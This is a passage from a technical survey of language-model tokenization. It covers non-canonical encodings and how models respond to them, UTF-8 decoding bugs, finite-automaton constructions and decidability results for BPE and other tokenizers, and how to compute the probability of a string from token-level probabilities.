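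Without a prompt, the rate of non-canonical output seems to be much higher. Vieira and colleagues prove that removing all non-canonical sequences from a model and rescaling the rest improves its average score on new text by −log₂ Z bits per text, where Z is the probability that the original model's output is canonical. They estimate the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B at 1.4 bits, which means about 38% of its unprompted texts are canonical.

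Chatzi and colleagues prove that under BPE, WordPiece and Unigram, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow, so one unusual token is enough to make an entire output non-canonical. In the three-token example, a token a directly before a token b stays there whatever is added later. The theorem helps explain why longer outputs are more often non-canonical. It applies to the step that turns a chunk into tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues extend it to tokenizers that first split text into chunks only under extra conditions. An example from Vieira and colleagues shows that GPT-2's tokenizer can't meet these conditions. When a text consists of "Hi," and two line breaks, the tokenizer encodes both breaks as one token, so a sequence with a separate token for each is non-canonical. If the letter "I" follows, the splitting rule separates the two breaks, so the sequence with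 separate tokens becomes canonical once "I" is added.

Non-canonical tokens also tend to cluster. When an OpenAI model translating longer texts into German split a word non-canonically, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted on a forum in 2026, reports preliminary experiments in which each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. A commenter on the post who ran separate tests found that 0 to 5% of tokens were non-canonical, with lower rates in larger models. These low rates per token are compatible with the much higher rates per output.

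A model reads its own earlier tokens at each step, so non-canonical output becomes input. In the next turn of a conversation, the model reads the same sequence if the program kept the token IDs, but the canonical sequence if the program stored the text and encoded it again. In the three-token example, encoding the text again would replace the model's 0, 1 with 2. A guarantee about a conversation therefore depends on whether the program stores token IDs or text.

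Other non-canonical sequences come from outside the model. An interface that accepts token IDs lets the user send any sequence, and a provider can prevent this by accepting only text. A program that encodes two pieces of text separately and joins the results can also produce a non-canonical sequence. Ghosh and Jyothi describe another source, which affects every input. Developers sometimes remove tokens from a finished model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer to support another language, and the new tokenizer's canonical encodings may be sequences that the old one never produced.

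Chatzi et al. and Vieira et al. independently propose keeping a model's own output canonical by giving probability zero, at each step, to every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Chatzi et al. avoid checking the whole vocabulary by adding random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability, ranking the tokens by the result, and taking the first one that keeps the sequence canonical. This gives the same distribution as removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling the others. For the Qwen model's German translations, the time per token rose from 0.018 to 0.019 seconds and the quality score fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

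With this method, the weaker guarantee would also cover the model's own output, provided the canonicity check is correct. For BPE alone, the check only needs to examine the previous token and the new one. Vieira and colleagues use such a check, but it ignores how text is split into chunks, so it sometimes forbids a canonical sequence. They corrected this with a list of exceptions collected from a corpus, but these exceptions let some non-canonical sequences through.

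### How models respond to non-canonical input

If models gave the same answers for every encoding of a text, the difference between the two guarantees would matter little in practice. Two large studies have tested whether they do. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 20 English benchmarks. They split the prompts either at random into smaller tokens than the canonical ones or into single characters. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi extended the tests to 27 languages, using two short-answer and four multiple-choice benchmarks. They re-encoded the whole prompt except for the system prompt and special tokens, and drew five random encodings of each text, with every possible encoding equally likely.

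| Study | Model | Loss with random encodings | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |

The losses are relative to the same model's score with canonical input. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and its loss is about twice as large across the 27 languages as in English. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and methods of choosing encodings differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi find the same pattern within their data. English scores stay fairly stable as the tokens get smaller, while scores for languages such as Basque and Hungarian fall much further. They also report larger losses for languages whose words the tokenizer already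 breaks into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi cite evidence, so far only for English, that a model's safety behaviour can differ between encodings of the same text.

Random encodings are usually longer than canonical ones, and the extra length alone might cause the losses. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark with encodings at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy was still lower in 23 of 24 languages, by 2.8 percentage points on average across all 24. So the position of the token boundaries affects accuracy even when the length barely changes. But an encoding of nearly the same length probably also shares most of its boundaries with the canonical one, so the test doesn't show how much of the full loss is due to length.

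Non-canonical input can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write large numbers, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into single characters raised accuracy on questions about what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. The canonical encoding is thus neither the best nor the worst case, and a bound proved for it may not hold for the others.

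The tolerance for unusual encodings comes mostly from instruction tuning. When a question is split into single-character tokens, models without instruction tuning produce text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model process such input as if it were full of spelling mistakes. A model trained only to continue text then continues the mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model answers in its own style.

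In one experiment, further training improved a model's accuracy but barely changed this tolerance. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on English questions, each in up to 30 different encodings. Accuracy across the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical input and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random encodings. They call this an effective mitigation, but the relative loss stayed almost the same, at 8.5% before and 8.6% after. Training on 30 canonical copies of each question brought most of the same improvement, so the model mainly became better at the task.

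These figures are all averages over a few encodings per text. They show that the models are not invariant, but they can't establish the stronger guarantee for even one Bengali sentence with 10⁶⁴ encodings.

### Tokens that are not characters

Decoding piece by piece, as in the three-token example, works as long as the strings consist of bytes. To display text, a program must also interpret the bytes as characters, which does not work piece by piece.

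UTF-8 allows only certain byte sequences. A character that starts with the byte E0 needs a second byte between A0 and BF and a third between 80 and BF, and some bytes, such as FF, never occur. A sequence that breaks these rules is ill-formed. Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one ill-formed token, the model can produce ill-formed output. Their proof is that the output could consist of that token alone. They state the result in terms of monoids, which are sets with an associative way of joining elements and a neutral element, here the empty string.

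The theorem applies to nearly all well-known models. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use tokens built from bytes without regard to character boundaries. Llama 2, Mistral's early models and Gemma allow only whole characters in ordinary tokens, but they also have the single-byte tokens that byte fallback needs. Many of those bytes are ill-formed on their own, so the theorem applies to these models too.

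Most decoders replace ill-formed bytes with the character U+FFFD, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary splits the Devanagari letter अ into two tokens. A program that decodes both tokens together gets अ, but one that decodes them separately and joins the results gets only replacement characters. Firestone and colleagues prove more generally that interpreting bytes as UTF-8 is not a homomorphism, which means that interpreting two parts and joining the results can differ from interpreting the whole.

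This caused bugs in several programs that run language models for other software and often send text to the user while the model is still generating. Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference decoded the new tokens on their own, and a user reported missing and garbled characters. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had similar problems. All four now keep the earlier tokens and release new text only when it ends in a complete character.

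The method is safe for adding tokens at the end, but not for joining two separately decoded texts. Firestone and colleagues show this with the opening word of the *Rigveda*, which is twelve tokens long in GPT-4's vocabulary. The fifth token ends in the middle of the letter न. If one program decodes the first five tokens and another decodes the last seven, joining their results does not restore that letter.

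Tools that force a model's output to follow a grammar had a related fault. The symbol ∀ has the bytes E2 88 80, and a tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another. A tool that checks whole characters can't recognise the first token as the start of a permitted symbol. Firestone and colleagues found such problems in Synchromesh and SynCode. They asked a model to answer 100 tweets with one emoji each, and version 0.2.0 of SynCode crashed every time. Version 0.3.0, which checks bytes instead of characters, never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji for 62% of the tweets.

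Whether a property of a model's output holds can depend on how the decoder treats ill-formed bytes. Suppose a theorem states that the output never contains "ab", and suppose the model produces the byte for "a", then FF, then the byte for "b". This output satisfies the theorem as a sequence of bytes, and also as text if the decoder replaces FF with U+FFFD. But if the decoder silently drops FF, the user sees "ab". The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping ill-formed bytes because the text on either side can join and take on a new meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code.

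## Tokenizers as finite automata, and what can be decided about them

A text can have too many encodings to list, but a small finite automaton can describe all of them. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, changes state after each symbol, and accepts the sequence if it stops in a state marked as final. A set of sequences is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its members.

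Automata are useful here because an algorithm can decide questions about everything they accept, including whether two automata accept the same set of sequences, which no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs. An automaton accepts at least one sequence if some path leads from its start state to a final state, and a graph search will find such a path. To compare two deterministic automata, an algorithm searches the pairs of states they can reach on the same input for a pair in which only one state is final. If there is no such pair, the automata accept the same set.

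A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. If the output of one transducer feeds into another, the two can be combined into a single finite-state transducer. This suits tokenizers, which work in stages.

### The three-token tokenizer, state by state

The tokenizer with the vocabulary {a, b, ab} needs two states. In the state "empty", the machine has written tokens for everything it has read. In the state "holding", it has read an "a" but not yet written a token for it, because the token depends on the next character.

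| State | Reads | Writes | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | a | nothing | holding |
| empty | b | b | empty |
| holding | a | a | holding |
| holding | b | ab | empty |
| holding | end of text | a | (stops) |

On "aab", the machine reads the first "a" and writes nothing. It reads the second "a" and writes the token a for the first one, then reads "b" and writes ab. The result is a, ab, with the IDs 0, 2.

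Keeping only the machine's outputs gives an automaton that accepts exactly the token sequences the encoder can produce. After writing the token a, the machine either has stopped or is in the state "holding", from which it can only write a or ab. So ID 0 never comes directly before ID 1. The first proof needed an argument about the merge rule, but a program could find this one by searching the graph.

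### Conditions on text carry over to tokens

Decoding is simpler than encoding. Geng, Gambhir and colleagues (2024), in *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism*, build on the fact that one can decode piece by piece:

κ(δ₁δ₂) = κ(δ₁)κ(δ₂).

A map with this property is a string homomorphism. The encoder is not one, because when two strings are concatenated, a merge can combine symbols from both.

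If a set S of strings is regular, then so is the set of all sequences that a homomorphism maps into S, by a standard theorem of automata theory. The decoder κ is a homomorphism, so the set κ⁻¹(S) of all token sequences that decode to a text in S is regular whenever S is. The stronger kind of guarantee has to cover this same set.

Suppose S contains the texts over {a, b} in which "bb" never occurs. An automaton for S needs three states: "the last character was not b", "the last character was b" and "bb has occurred". To get an automaton that reads tokens, we keep these states but give each one a transition per token instead of per character. A token's transition leads to the state that the old automaton would reach by reading the token's characters in order. The token ab, for example, leads from either of the first two states to "the last character was b", and the token b leads from there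 to "bb has occurred". The new automaton therefore rejects the token sequences (b, b) and (ab, b) but accepts (ab, ab).

The theorem also holds for context-free sets, which an automaton can recognise if it has a stack as extra memory. Correctly nested brackets are the usual example. The tokens for such text look irregular. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes three nested pairs of brackets as `[[`, `[]` and `]]`, but four pairs as `[[`, `[`, `[]`, `]]` and `]`. Geng and colleagues' machine puts each token's characters into a buffer, where an ordinary bracket checker reads them. A context-free grammar written for text therefore also defines a context-free set of token sequences.

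The decoder must produce bytes for this to work, because interpreting bytes as characters is not a homomorphism. Geng and colleagues therefore replace each character in a grammar with its UTF-8 bytes. Post-processing, which they list among the decoder's steps, can also break the homomorphism. For example, a decoder that removes a leading space from the text treats the first token differently from the others. One extra start state in the automaton can handle this case.

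Libraries that force a model's output to match a pattern use the same construction. Cognetta and Okazaki (2025), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, point out that the resulting automaton also accepts non-canonical token sequences. Suppose a model may only write "racecar", which its tokenizer encodes as race, car. If the model starts with the likely token r, it can still complete the word, for instance as r, a, ce, car. To exclude such results, one intersects the automaton with a second one that accepts exactly the canonical sequences. This also works for context-free grammars, because the intersection of a context-free set with a regular one is context-free. Geng and colleagues left the structure of the set of canonical sequences partly open, but for BPE the set is regular.

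### BPE as a chain of small machines

BPE seems a poor fit for a finite automaton, which reads from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. BPE applies merges in order of rank, and the merges form a tree, like the parse of a sentence. Both facts suggest that it needs a stack. Cognetta and Okazaki give the example of "topology" with the merge rules t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o and lo+gy, in that order. The encoder joins "to" at the beginning, then "gy" at the end, then "lo" and "po" in the middle, and finally "lo" and "gy", which gives "to", "po", "logy".

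It does not, because on a proper list of rules a single pass through the list gives the same tokens. Each step of that pass applies one rule, which a transducer with three states can do. Cognetta and Okazaki call this transducer a merge gadget. The gadget for a+b holds back each a until it reads the next token. If that token is b, it writes ab, and if it is another a, it writes one a and keeps holding the other. For any other token, it goes through its third state to write the held a before the new token. The transducer for the three-token example is this gadget without the third state, because its alphabet has no characters besides a and b.

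Chaining the gadgets in order of rank gives the whole encoder. With the rules a+b, b+c, c+c and ab+c, the string "bcababcc" changes as follows:

- after a+b: b, c, ab, ab, c, c
- after b+c: bc, ab, ab, c, c
- after c+c: bc, ab, ab, cc
- after ab+c: bc, ab, ab, cc

The last rule does not apply because c+c has already joined the c after the second ab to another c. The chain can also start from an automaton for a set of strings instead of a single string, and it then outputs an automaton for the canonical encodings of the whole set, even if the set is infinite.

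Cognetta and Okazaki prove that if one reduces the automaton to its smallest equivalent form after each rule, its size stays polynomial in the sizes of the starting automaton, the rule list and the vocabulary. If each gadget instead tripled the number of states, which is the worst case for a single rule, thirty rules would multiply the number of states by about 2 × 10¹⁴.

In *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024) had already built the automaton of canonical sequences without transducers. They start with an automaton that reads single characters as tokens and change it one rule at a time. For each rule u+v, they find every path that reads u and then v, and add a direct transition labelled uv. To prevent u from being followed by v, they then copy the state between the two, leave out the copy's transition for v, and redirect to the copy every u transition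 that led to the original state.

In the three-token example, the starting automaton accepts all strings and has one state, with a loop for a and a loop for b. The rule a+b adds a second state, from which b is not allowed. Counting the paths of length ten through these two states gives the 17,711 canonical sequences of ten tokens. If we now add a second rule, ab+a, the construction gives three states:

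| State | a | b | ab | aba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | start | B | A |
| A (after a or aba) | A | not allowed | B | A |
| B (after ab) | not allowed | start | B | A |

The table correctly shows that b can't follow aba, since the encoder turns "abab" into ab, ab. Someone writing the table by hand could easily miss this.

When the starting automaton accepts all strings, each rule adds at most one state, so m rules give at most m + 1 states. The construction takes time proportional to the number of starting states, the size of the vocabulary and the square of the number of rules. The resulting automaton can be used to check whether a token sequence is canonical. One can also decide whether two proper lists define the same tokenizer by comparing their automata.

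Cognetta and Okazaki measured the size of such automata for tokenizers they trained on a small Wikipedia corpus.

| Vocabulary | States | Transitions | Full size | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 827 | 3.1 million | 61.8 MB | 2.4 MB |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 14.4 million | 317.7 MB | 15.9 MB |
| 16,000 | 3,800 | 55.6 million | 1.3 GB | 70.3 MB |
| 32,000 | 6,400 | 173 million | 4.5 GB | 449.9 MB |

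The number of states is modest, but almost every token can follow almost every other, so a vocabulary eight times as large gives 56 times as many transitions. Only the previous token determines which tokens may come next, so the compressed version stores each token's forbidden successors and treats the rest as allowed. Current models with vocabularies of 256,000 tokens would need far more space.

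The automaton is useful for encoding sets of strings. Cognetta and Okazaki used it to find the canonical encodings of nearly 90,000 strings, each within one edit of one of a hundred chosen words. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this took 0.45 seconds using a prebuilt automaton and 229 seconds when they chained the gadgets from scratch. For one ordinary paragraph, however, the automaton was 70 times slower than Hugging Face's tokenizer. They also give a transducer for WordPiece. For Unigram, their framework produces an automaton of all the segmentations the encoder has to score, but not one for the highest-scoring segmentation.

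These constructions cover the merges and the longest-match step, but Cognetta and Okazaki warn that the preprocessing in modern tokenizers may not be expressible as transducers.

### Checking cuts instead of computing them

Nidhögg's *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* covers more of the pipeline by requiring the automaton only to check a proposed tokenization, not to produce one. The input is a marked string, in which each byte comes with a bit that is 1 if a token boundary follows the byte and 0 otherwise. The last bit is always 0. For example, a tokenizer with the tokens ab and b that always chooses the longest match cuts "bab" into b and ab, so the bits are 1, 0, 0. It can't encode "ba", so no marking of "ba" is correct.

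Nidhögg calls a tokenizer finitely verifiable if a finite automaton, called the verifier, accepts exactly the marked strings whose marks match the tokenizer's own cuts. This verifier is different from a neural network verifier.

Checking a proposed tokenization is strictly easier than computing one. Suppose the tokens are "a" and every string of one or more a's followed by a "b", again with the longest match. After reading a thousand a's, a program still can't place the first cut, because a "b" at the end would turn the whole text into one token. No machine with a fixed number of states can write the cuts after a limited delay. But an automaton that is given the cuts can check them. If there is a cut after the first "a", it only has to make sure that no "b" follows that run of a's.

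Given a verifier, Nidhögg proves that four questions are decidable. The tokenizer with the tokens ab and b serves as the example.

| Decision | Question | Answer for the tokens ab and b |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Does a given piece of text fix a token boundary wherever it occurs? | "ab" always begins a token, but "b" does not, as the string "ab" shows |
| Boundary gap | How far can a text run without a boundary? | Two bytes |
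| Realizability | Can a generator always avoid dead ends? | Yes, if it writes b after every a |
| Equivalence | Do two tokenizers encode the same strings and cut them in the same places? | Adding the token a makes new strings such as "a" encodable but moves no cuts in the others |

Each decision is a search of a finite graph. For certification, the program runs the verifier alongside a pattern matcher and looks for an accepted marking in which the pattern occurs without the promised boundary. If it finds one, the path to it gives a counterexample. The boundary gap is unlimited if the verifier has a usable cycle whose bits are all 0. Otherwise, the longest path without a boundary gives its exact value. For realizability, the program works backwards from the final states to find every state from which the verifier can still accept, and allows only steps that lead to those states. A generator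 restricted this way never reaches a dead end, but it may run forever. For equivalence, the program runs the two verifiers side by side and returns a string on which they differ, if one exists.

Nidhögg applied the decisions to BERT's vocabulary, without the unknown token or the stages that clean the text, remove accents and split it into words. The vocabulary file lists 997 single characters, then 28,526 further entries. With all these entries, the boundary gap is 18, the length of "telecommunications". With only the first 4,096 of the further entries, the tokenizer cuts "electoral" into el, e, c, tor, al. Adding the next entry, "electoral" itself, changes this result, and the equivalence decision returns that word as the difference. A program therefore can't safely reuse tokens it stored before such an update.

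The text on either side of a certified boundary may have no encoding of its own. Suppose a WordPiece tokenizer can start words with "a" or "ab" and continue them with "b". It splits "abb" into "ab" and "b", and the pattern "bb" always has a boundary in the middle. But the second piece, "b", can't be encoded alone because no word may start with it. Nidhögg gives another procedure that decides when cutting at a certified boundary is safe. Such cuts are always safe for BPE and longest-match tokenizers.

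### Joining stages, and the price of a verifier

Nidhögg proves that four ways of building a larger tokenizer from smaller ones keep it finitely verifiable:

- passing the tokens from one stage to another
- restricting the input to a regular set of strings
- splitting the text wherever the type of character changes, for example from letters to digits
- adding single-byte tokens for text that the vocabulary does not cover

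All the decisions then apply to the combined tokenizer. The answers can change. For example, if the input is restricted to strings of b's, "b" does always begin a token. The list leaves out normalisation because it replaces characters, and a marked string can only record where the tokenizer cuts the text it was given. Including normalisation would require a separate transducer in front of the tokenizer, if the normaliser can be expressed as one.

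When one stage passes its tokens to another, the proof also needs an automaton that names each token, because cuts alone do not determine names. In Nidhögg's example, the token a has two names, X and Y, so two tokenizers can cut every string identically while one always uses X and the other always uses Y. Equal cuts guarantee equal input to the network only if both tokenizers also assign the same ID to each piece.

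All these results require the verifier as input. The tokenizer's source code is not enough, even with a promise that a verifier exists. To show this, Nidhögg takes an arbitrary program M and defines a tokenizer that runs M for as many steps as the text has characters. If M halts within those steps, the tokenizer returns the whole text as one token. Otherwise, it splits the text into single characters. A verifier exists in either case. If M never halts, the verifier accepts only single-character tokens, and if M halts after t steps, it treats texts shorter than t characters differently from the rest. The boundary gap is one if M never halts and unlimited if it does, so a procedure that could tell from the code whether the gap is limited would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

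Most tokenizers exist only as code, so someone has to build the verifier and show that it matches the code. Nidhögg tested the BPE verifier against a reference encoder on about 25,000 short strings. The verifier's size is also an obstacle. For a rule list trained on JSON data, it has 4,063 states with 64 rules, 69,773 with 128 and 841,141 with 256, while GPT-2 has 50,000 rules. The theorems cover BPE lists of that size, but the programs have only been run on lists hundreds of times shorter.

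### How far back a boundary can depend on context

For BPE alone, other methods can handle full-size rule lists. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) showed that adding text at the end changes only a limited number of earlier tokens, but they left open how far the effect of adding text at the beginning can reach. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) answers this question for every rule list, using the SentencePiece definition of BPE.

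With the single rule a+a, the string "aaaa" becomes aa, aa. Adding an "a" to the front gives aa, aa, a, which moves every boundary by one character relative to the original text. The same happens with any even number of a's, so there is no limit to how far the change can reach. Nidhögg gives a procedure that decides, for any list of rules, whether there is a limit and computes it if there is one. The procedure takes polynomial time in the total length of the rules written out in full.

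A simpler test works if every rule that creates a token comes before all the rules that use it, as in GPT-2's list. The reach is then unlimited exactly when the list has a rule t+t, joining a token to a copy of itself, and the rules before it encode the string tt as two separate tokens t. Such a rule is enough because it pairs a long row of t's from the left, so one more t in front shifts every pair. Without such a rule, every rule that applies joins two different tokens. Its matches then never overlap, so one pass can shift by at most one token the point where the two tokenizations start to agree. Adding these shifts over the whole list gives a finite limit.

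The condition on earlier rules matters. With the rules a+b, b+a and ba+ba, the first rule turns "baba" into b, ab, a, so the last rule never has two adjacent ba tokens to merge. The change then reaches at most two characters.

GPT-2's list contains 244 effective rules of this kind, the first of which is rule 42. In the lists of Llama 3 and OpenAI's cl100k and o200k, the first rule, which joins two spaces, is already of this kind. So for all four, text at the beginning can move boundaries arbitrarily far away. Later text can also move earlier boundaries, but in GPT-2 only up to 129 bytes away, a much more useful limit than the earlier bound of 50,000 tokens.

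These figures are for the merges alone. Splitting the text into chunks stops the effect at each chunk boundary, but Nidhögg notes that a chunk can be arbitrarily long. The worst case is also not typical. The first 64 rules of GPT-2's list already include an effective t+t, yet in a sample of JSON text, patterns of at most three bytes determined 928 boundaries per 1,024 bytes. However, with so few rules, most tokens are single bytes, and the full list would leave fewer boundaries to find.

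Moving boundaries does not necessarily change many token IDs, as the row of a's shows, but it can change all of them on lists that violate the ordering condition. Nidhögg gives a list of six rules that encodes any number of copies of "aabb" as that many tokens aabb. With one "b" in front, the same text becomes a row of tokens baab, followed by a b. On an ordered list of m rules, changing one character never changes more than (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 tokens. For GPT-2 that is about 1.25 billion tokens, which is too large a bound to be useful in practice.

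A proof about the tokens of a user's message therefore may not hold when a developer adds text before the message, unless a special token separates the two and the tokenizer picks out special tokens before it merges anything.

The same paper gives a test for whether two BPE tokenizers are equal. They are equal exactly when they have the same canonical tokens and the same canonical pairs of adjacent tokens. If they differ, they differ on some string of at most 2M − 1 characters, where M is the length of the longest canonical token in either. For example, if one tokenizer applies the rule a+b before b+b and another applies them in reverse order, the shortest string they encode differently is "abb", which the first encodes as ab, b and the second as a, bb. Equality can therefore be decided with a finite number of checks, but the number is large for real tokenizers, since a vocabulary of 50,000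 has 2.5 billion pairs.

### What finite automata cannot describe

If a tokenizer accepts only texts with correctly nested brackets, no finite automaton can check it, because the automaton would have to count open brackets without limit. A tokenizer that accepts every text can also be impossible for a finite automaton to check, as Nidhögg shows with the vocabulary {a, b, ab}. The example tokenizer cuts text into single characters, except that it joins an "ab" at the beginning if the rest of the text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It can encode every string over {a, b}, but checking its first cut also requires counting without limit.

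No widely used tokenizer follows such a rule. The difficult parts are the ones defined only in code, such as the regular-expression engine, the normaliser and the chat template. Some of them may have an equivalent automaton, but somebody has to find it and prove that it matches the code.

The automata also leave out the neural network, which computes with real numbers, and none of the four decisions concerns its output. In the formula Q(f(E(δ))), automata only describe the sequences δ that the guarantee has to cover. This does meet Agarwal and colleagues' requirement that a proof have a set of token sequences with a structure it can use. Transducers can also help convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities of text, but the network still has to compute the token probabilities. For example, a three-state automaton describes every token sequence whose text avoids "bb", but proving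 something about a model's response to all of them still requires bounding the network's output along every accepted path, and these paths can be arbitrarily long.

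## The probability of a string when the model scores tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, but users read text. The probability p(δ) of a token sequence δ is the product of the model's next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping at the end. Several sequences can decode to the same string s, so the probability that a user sees s is the sum

P(s) = Σ p(δ), over all δ with κ(δ) = s.

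Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, point out that the encoder τ does not appear in this formula. The encoder shaped the training data, but after training only the model and the decoder determine what text comes out.

### A sum with two terms

Take the vocabulary {a, b, ab} and a made-up model that writes at most two tokens. Its next-token probabilities are:

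| | a | b | ab | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After ab | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The model produces the canonical encoding of "ab", the single token ab, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It produces the other encoding, a followed by b, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and then always stops. So P("ab") is 0.28, and counting only the canonical encoding misses 11% of that probability.

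Researchers often use the canonical probability anyway, and for short, ordinary text it seems to be a good approximation. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated the sum for strings from a set of quiz questions and never found it meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. Rare words can be exceptions. Google's Gemma assigns 52% of the probability of "tongueless" to the encoding "tongue" and "less", and 47% to the canonical encoding. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical encoding has 0.04% and another encoding has 99.5%.

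The gap can be large on longer text. Vieira and colleagues scored the first 4,000 bytes of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3.1 8B. The score was 0.66 bits per byte for the canonical encoding and 0.53 for an approximation of the sum, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Over 100 bytes, that difference makes the text several thousand times more probable under the approximate sum. WikiText puts spaces around punctuation and writes "guest-starring" as "guest @-@ starring", and this unusual formatting may explain part of the gap. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira and colleagues show a WikiText passage for which GPT-2 assigns the canonical encoding only 2.7% of the probability and assigns three other encodings more.

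### Prompts that end inside a token

A similar error affects the next character after a prompt. Suppose the prompt in the three-token example is "a". A program normally encodes it as the token a and uses the model's probabilities for the next token, where "b" has a probability of 0.1. But a text that starts with "a" can also start with the token ab. The probability that the model's output starts with "a" is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability that it starts with "ab" is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. The correct probability that "b" follows "a" is therefore 0.53 / 0.8, or about 0.66.

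Real models make the same error because in their training data a word's usual token never appears split into smaller tokens. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B the prompt "natural language processin", and the model assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. A single space at the end of a prompt can also cause the error. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 continues with " one" with probability 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005, and the model writes "ills of the world are seen" instead.

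In English, users can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space, since the tokenizer attaches spaces to the start of the next word. This doesn't work in languages without spaces, in languages with long compounds, or in program code. Across seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, as do 3% to 38% of German ones. In code, at least half of all punctuation marks fall somewhere other than the end of a token for six of the seven tokenizers. Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the answer, cut off at a word boundary inside a token. The correct next token was about a thousand times less probable than when they cut the answer at a token boundary, and larger models did no better.

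A common repair, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to start with the removed text. Removing one token is not always enough. For example, GPT-2 encodes the end of "Hello, worl" as " wor" and "l". After token healing removes the "l", "l" is still the most likely choice to follow " wor", and the model goes on to write "worlwide".

The exact solution uses what Vieira and colleagues call a covering. A token sequence belongs to the covering of s if its text starts with s but would not without the last token. For "a", the covering consists of the single-token sequences a and ab. For "ab", it consists of the single token ab and the token a followed by the token b. Any output whose text starts with s begins with exactly one sequence in the covering, the one ending with the token that completes s. The probability that the text starts with s is therefore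 the sum of the probabilities that the output begins with each of these sequences. This holds whenever every token adds at least one character, and it replaces a sum over infinitely many possible outputs with a finite one.

The finite sum can still have many terms. The covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, although the one that ends in " world" has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the K most probable sequences at each step, counting sequences that differ only in their last token as one. With K = 8, Llama 3.1 8B processes 27 bytes per second, compared with 3 for K = 128, and its next-byte probabilities are almost identical.

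Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, shrink the covering for BPE in another way, by keeping only canonical sequences. Because later text can change only a limited number of earlier tokens, the remaining sequences differ only near the end of the prompt. In their test, the model processed 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary encoding and 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering. Xu and colleagues found that the method raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100%. Hayase and colleagues call the method exact up to the probability of non-canonical sequences. In the three-token example, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.53 for outputs that start with "ab".

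### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

Geh and colleagues prove that computing P(s) is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. It is therefore also NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Their proof starts from a formula with n true-or-false variables and K clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions on the variables, at least one of which must hold. They build a string of n copies of "abc" followed by K copies of "d", with the vocabulary {a, bc, ab, c, d}. Each "abc" can be split into a and bc, which stands for "true", or into ab and c, which stands for "false", so every encoding of the string corresponds to one way of setting the variables.

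They then choose a model that gives every encoding of the "abc" part the same probability, 0.405ⁿ. At the k-th "d", the model gives the token d a probability close to 1 if the earlier splits satisfy clause k, and close to 0 otherwise. An encoding therefore contributes about 0.405ⁿ to the sum if it satisfies every clause and almost nothing if it doesn't. Dividing the sum by 0.405ⁿ and rounding gives the number of solutions.

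In this theorem, the string, the vocabulary and the model are all part of the input. The model may use any next-token probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that a program can compute in polynomial time. The theorem does not show that the sum is hard to compute for one particular model, such as Llama 3, or for ordinary English. If each token's probability depends only on the token before it, dynamic programming computes the sum quickly. The sum is hard to compute in the theorem's construction because the probability of each "d" depends on splits arbitrarily far back, and a transformer's attention can also use tokens from far back.

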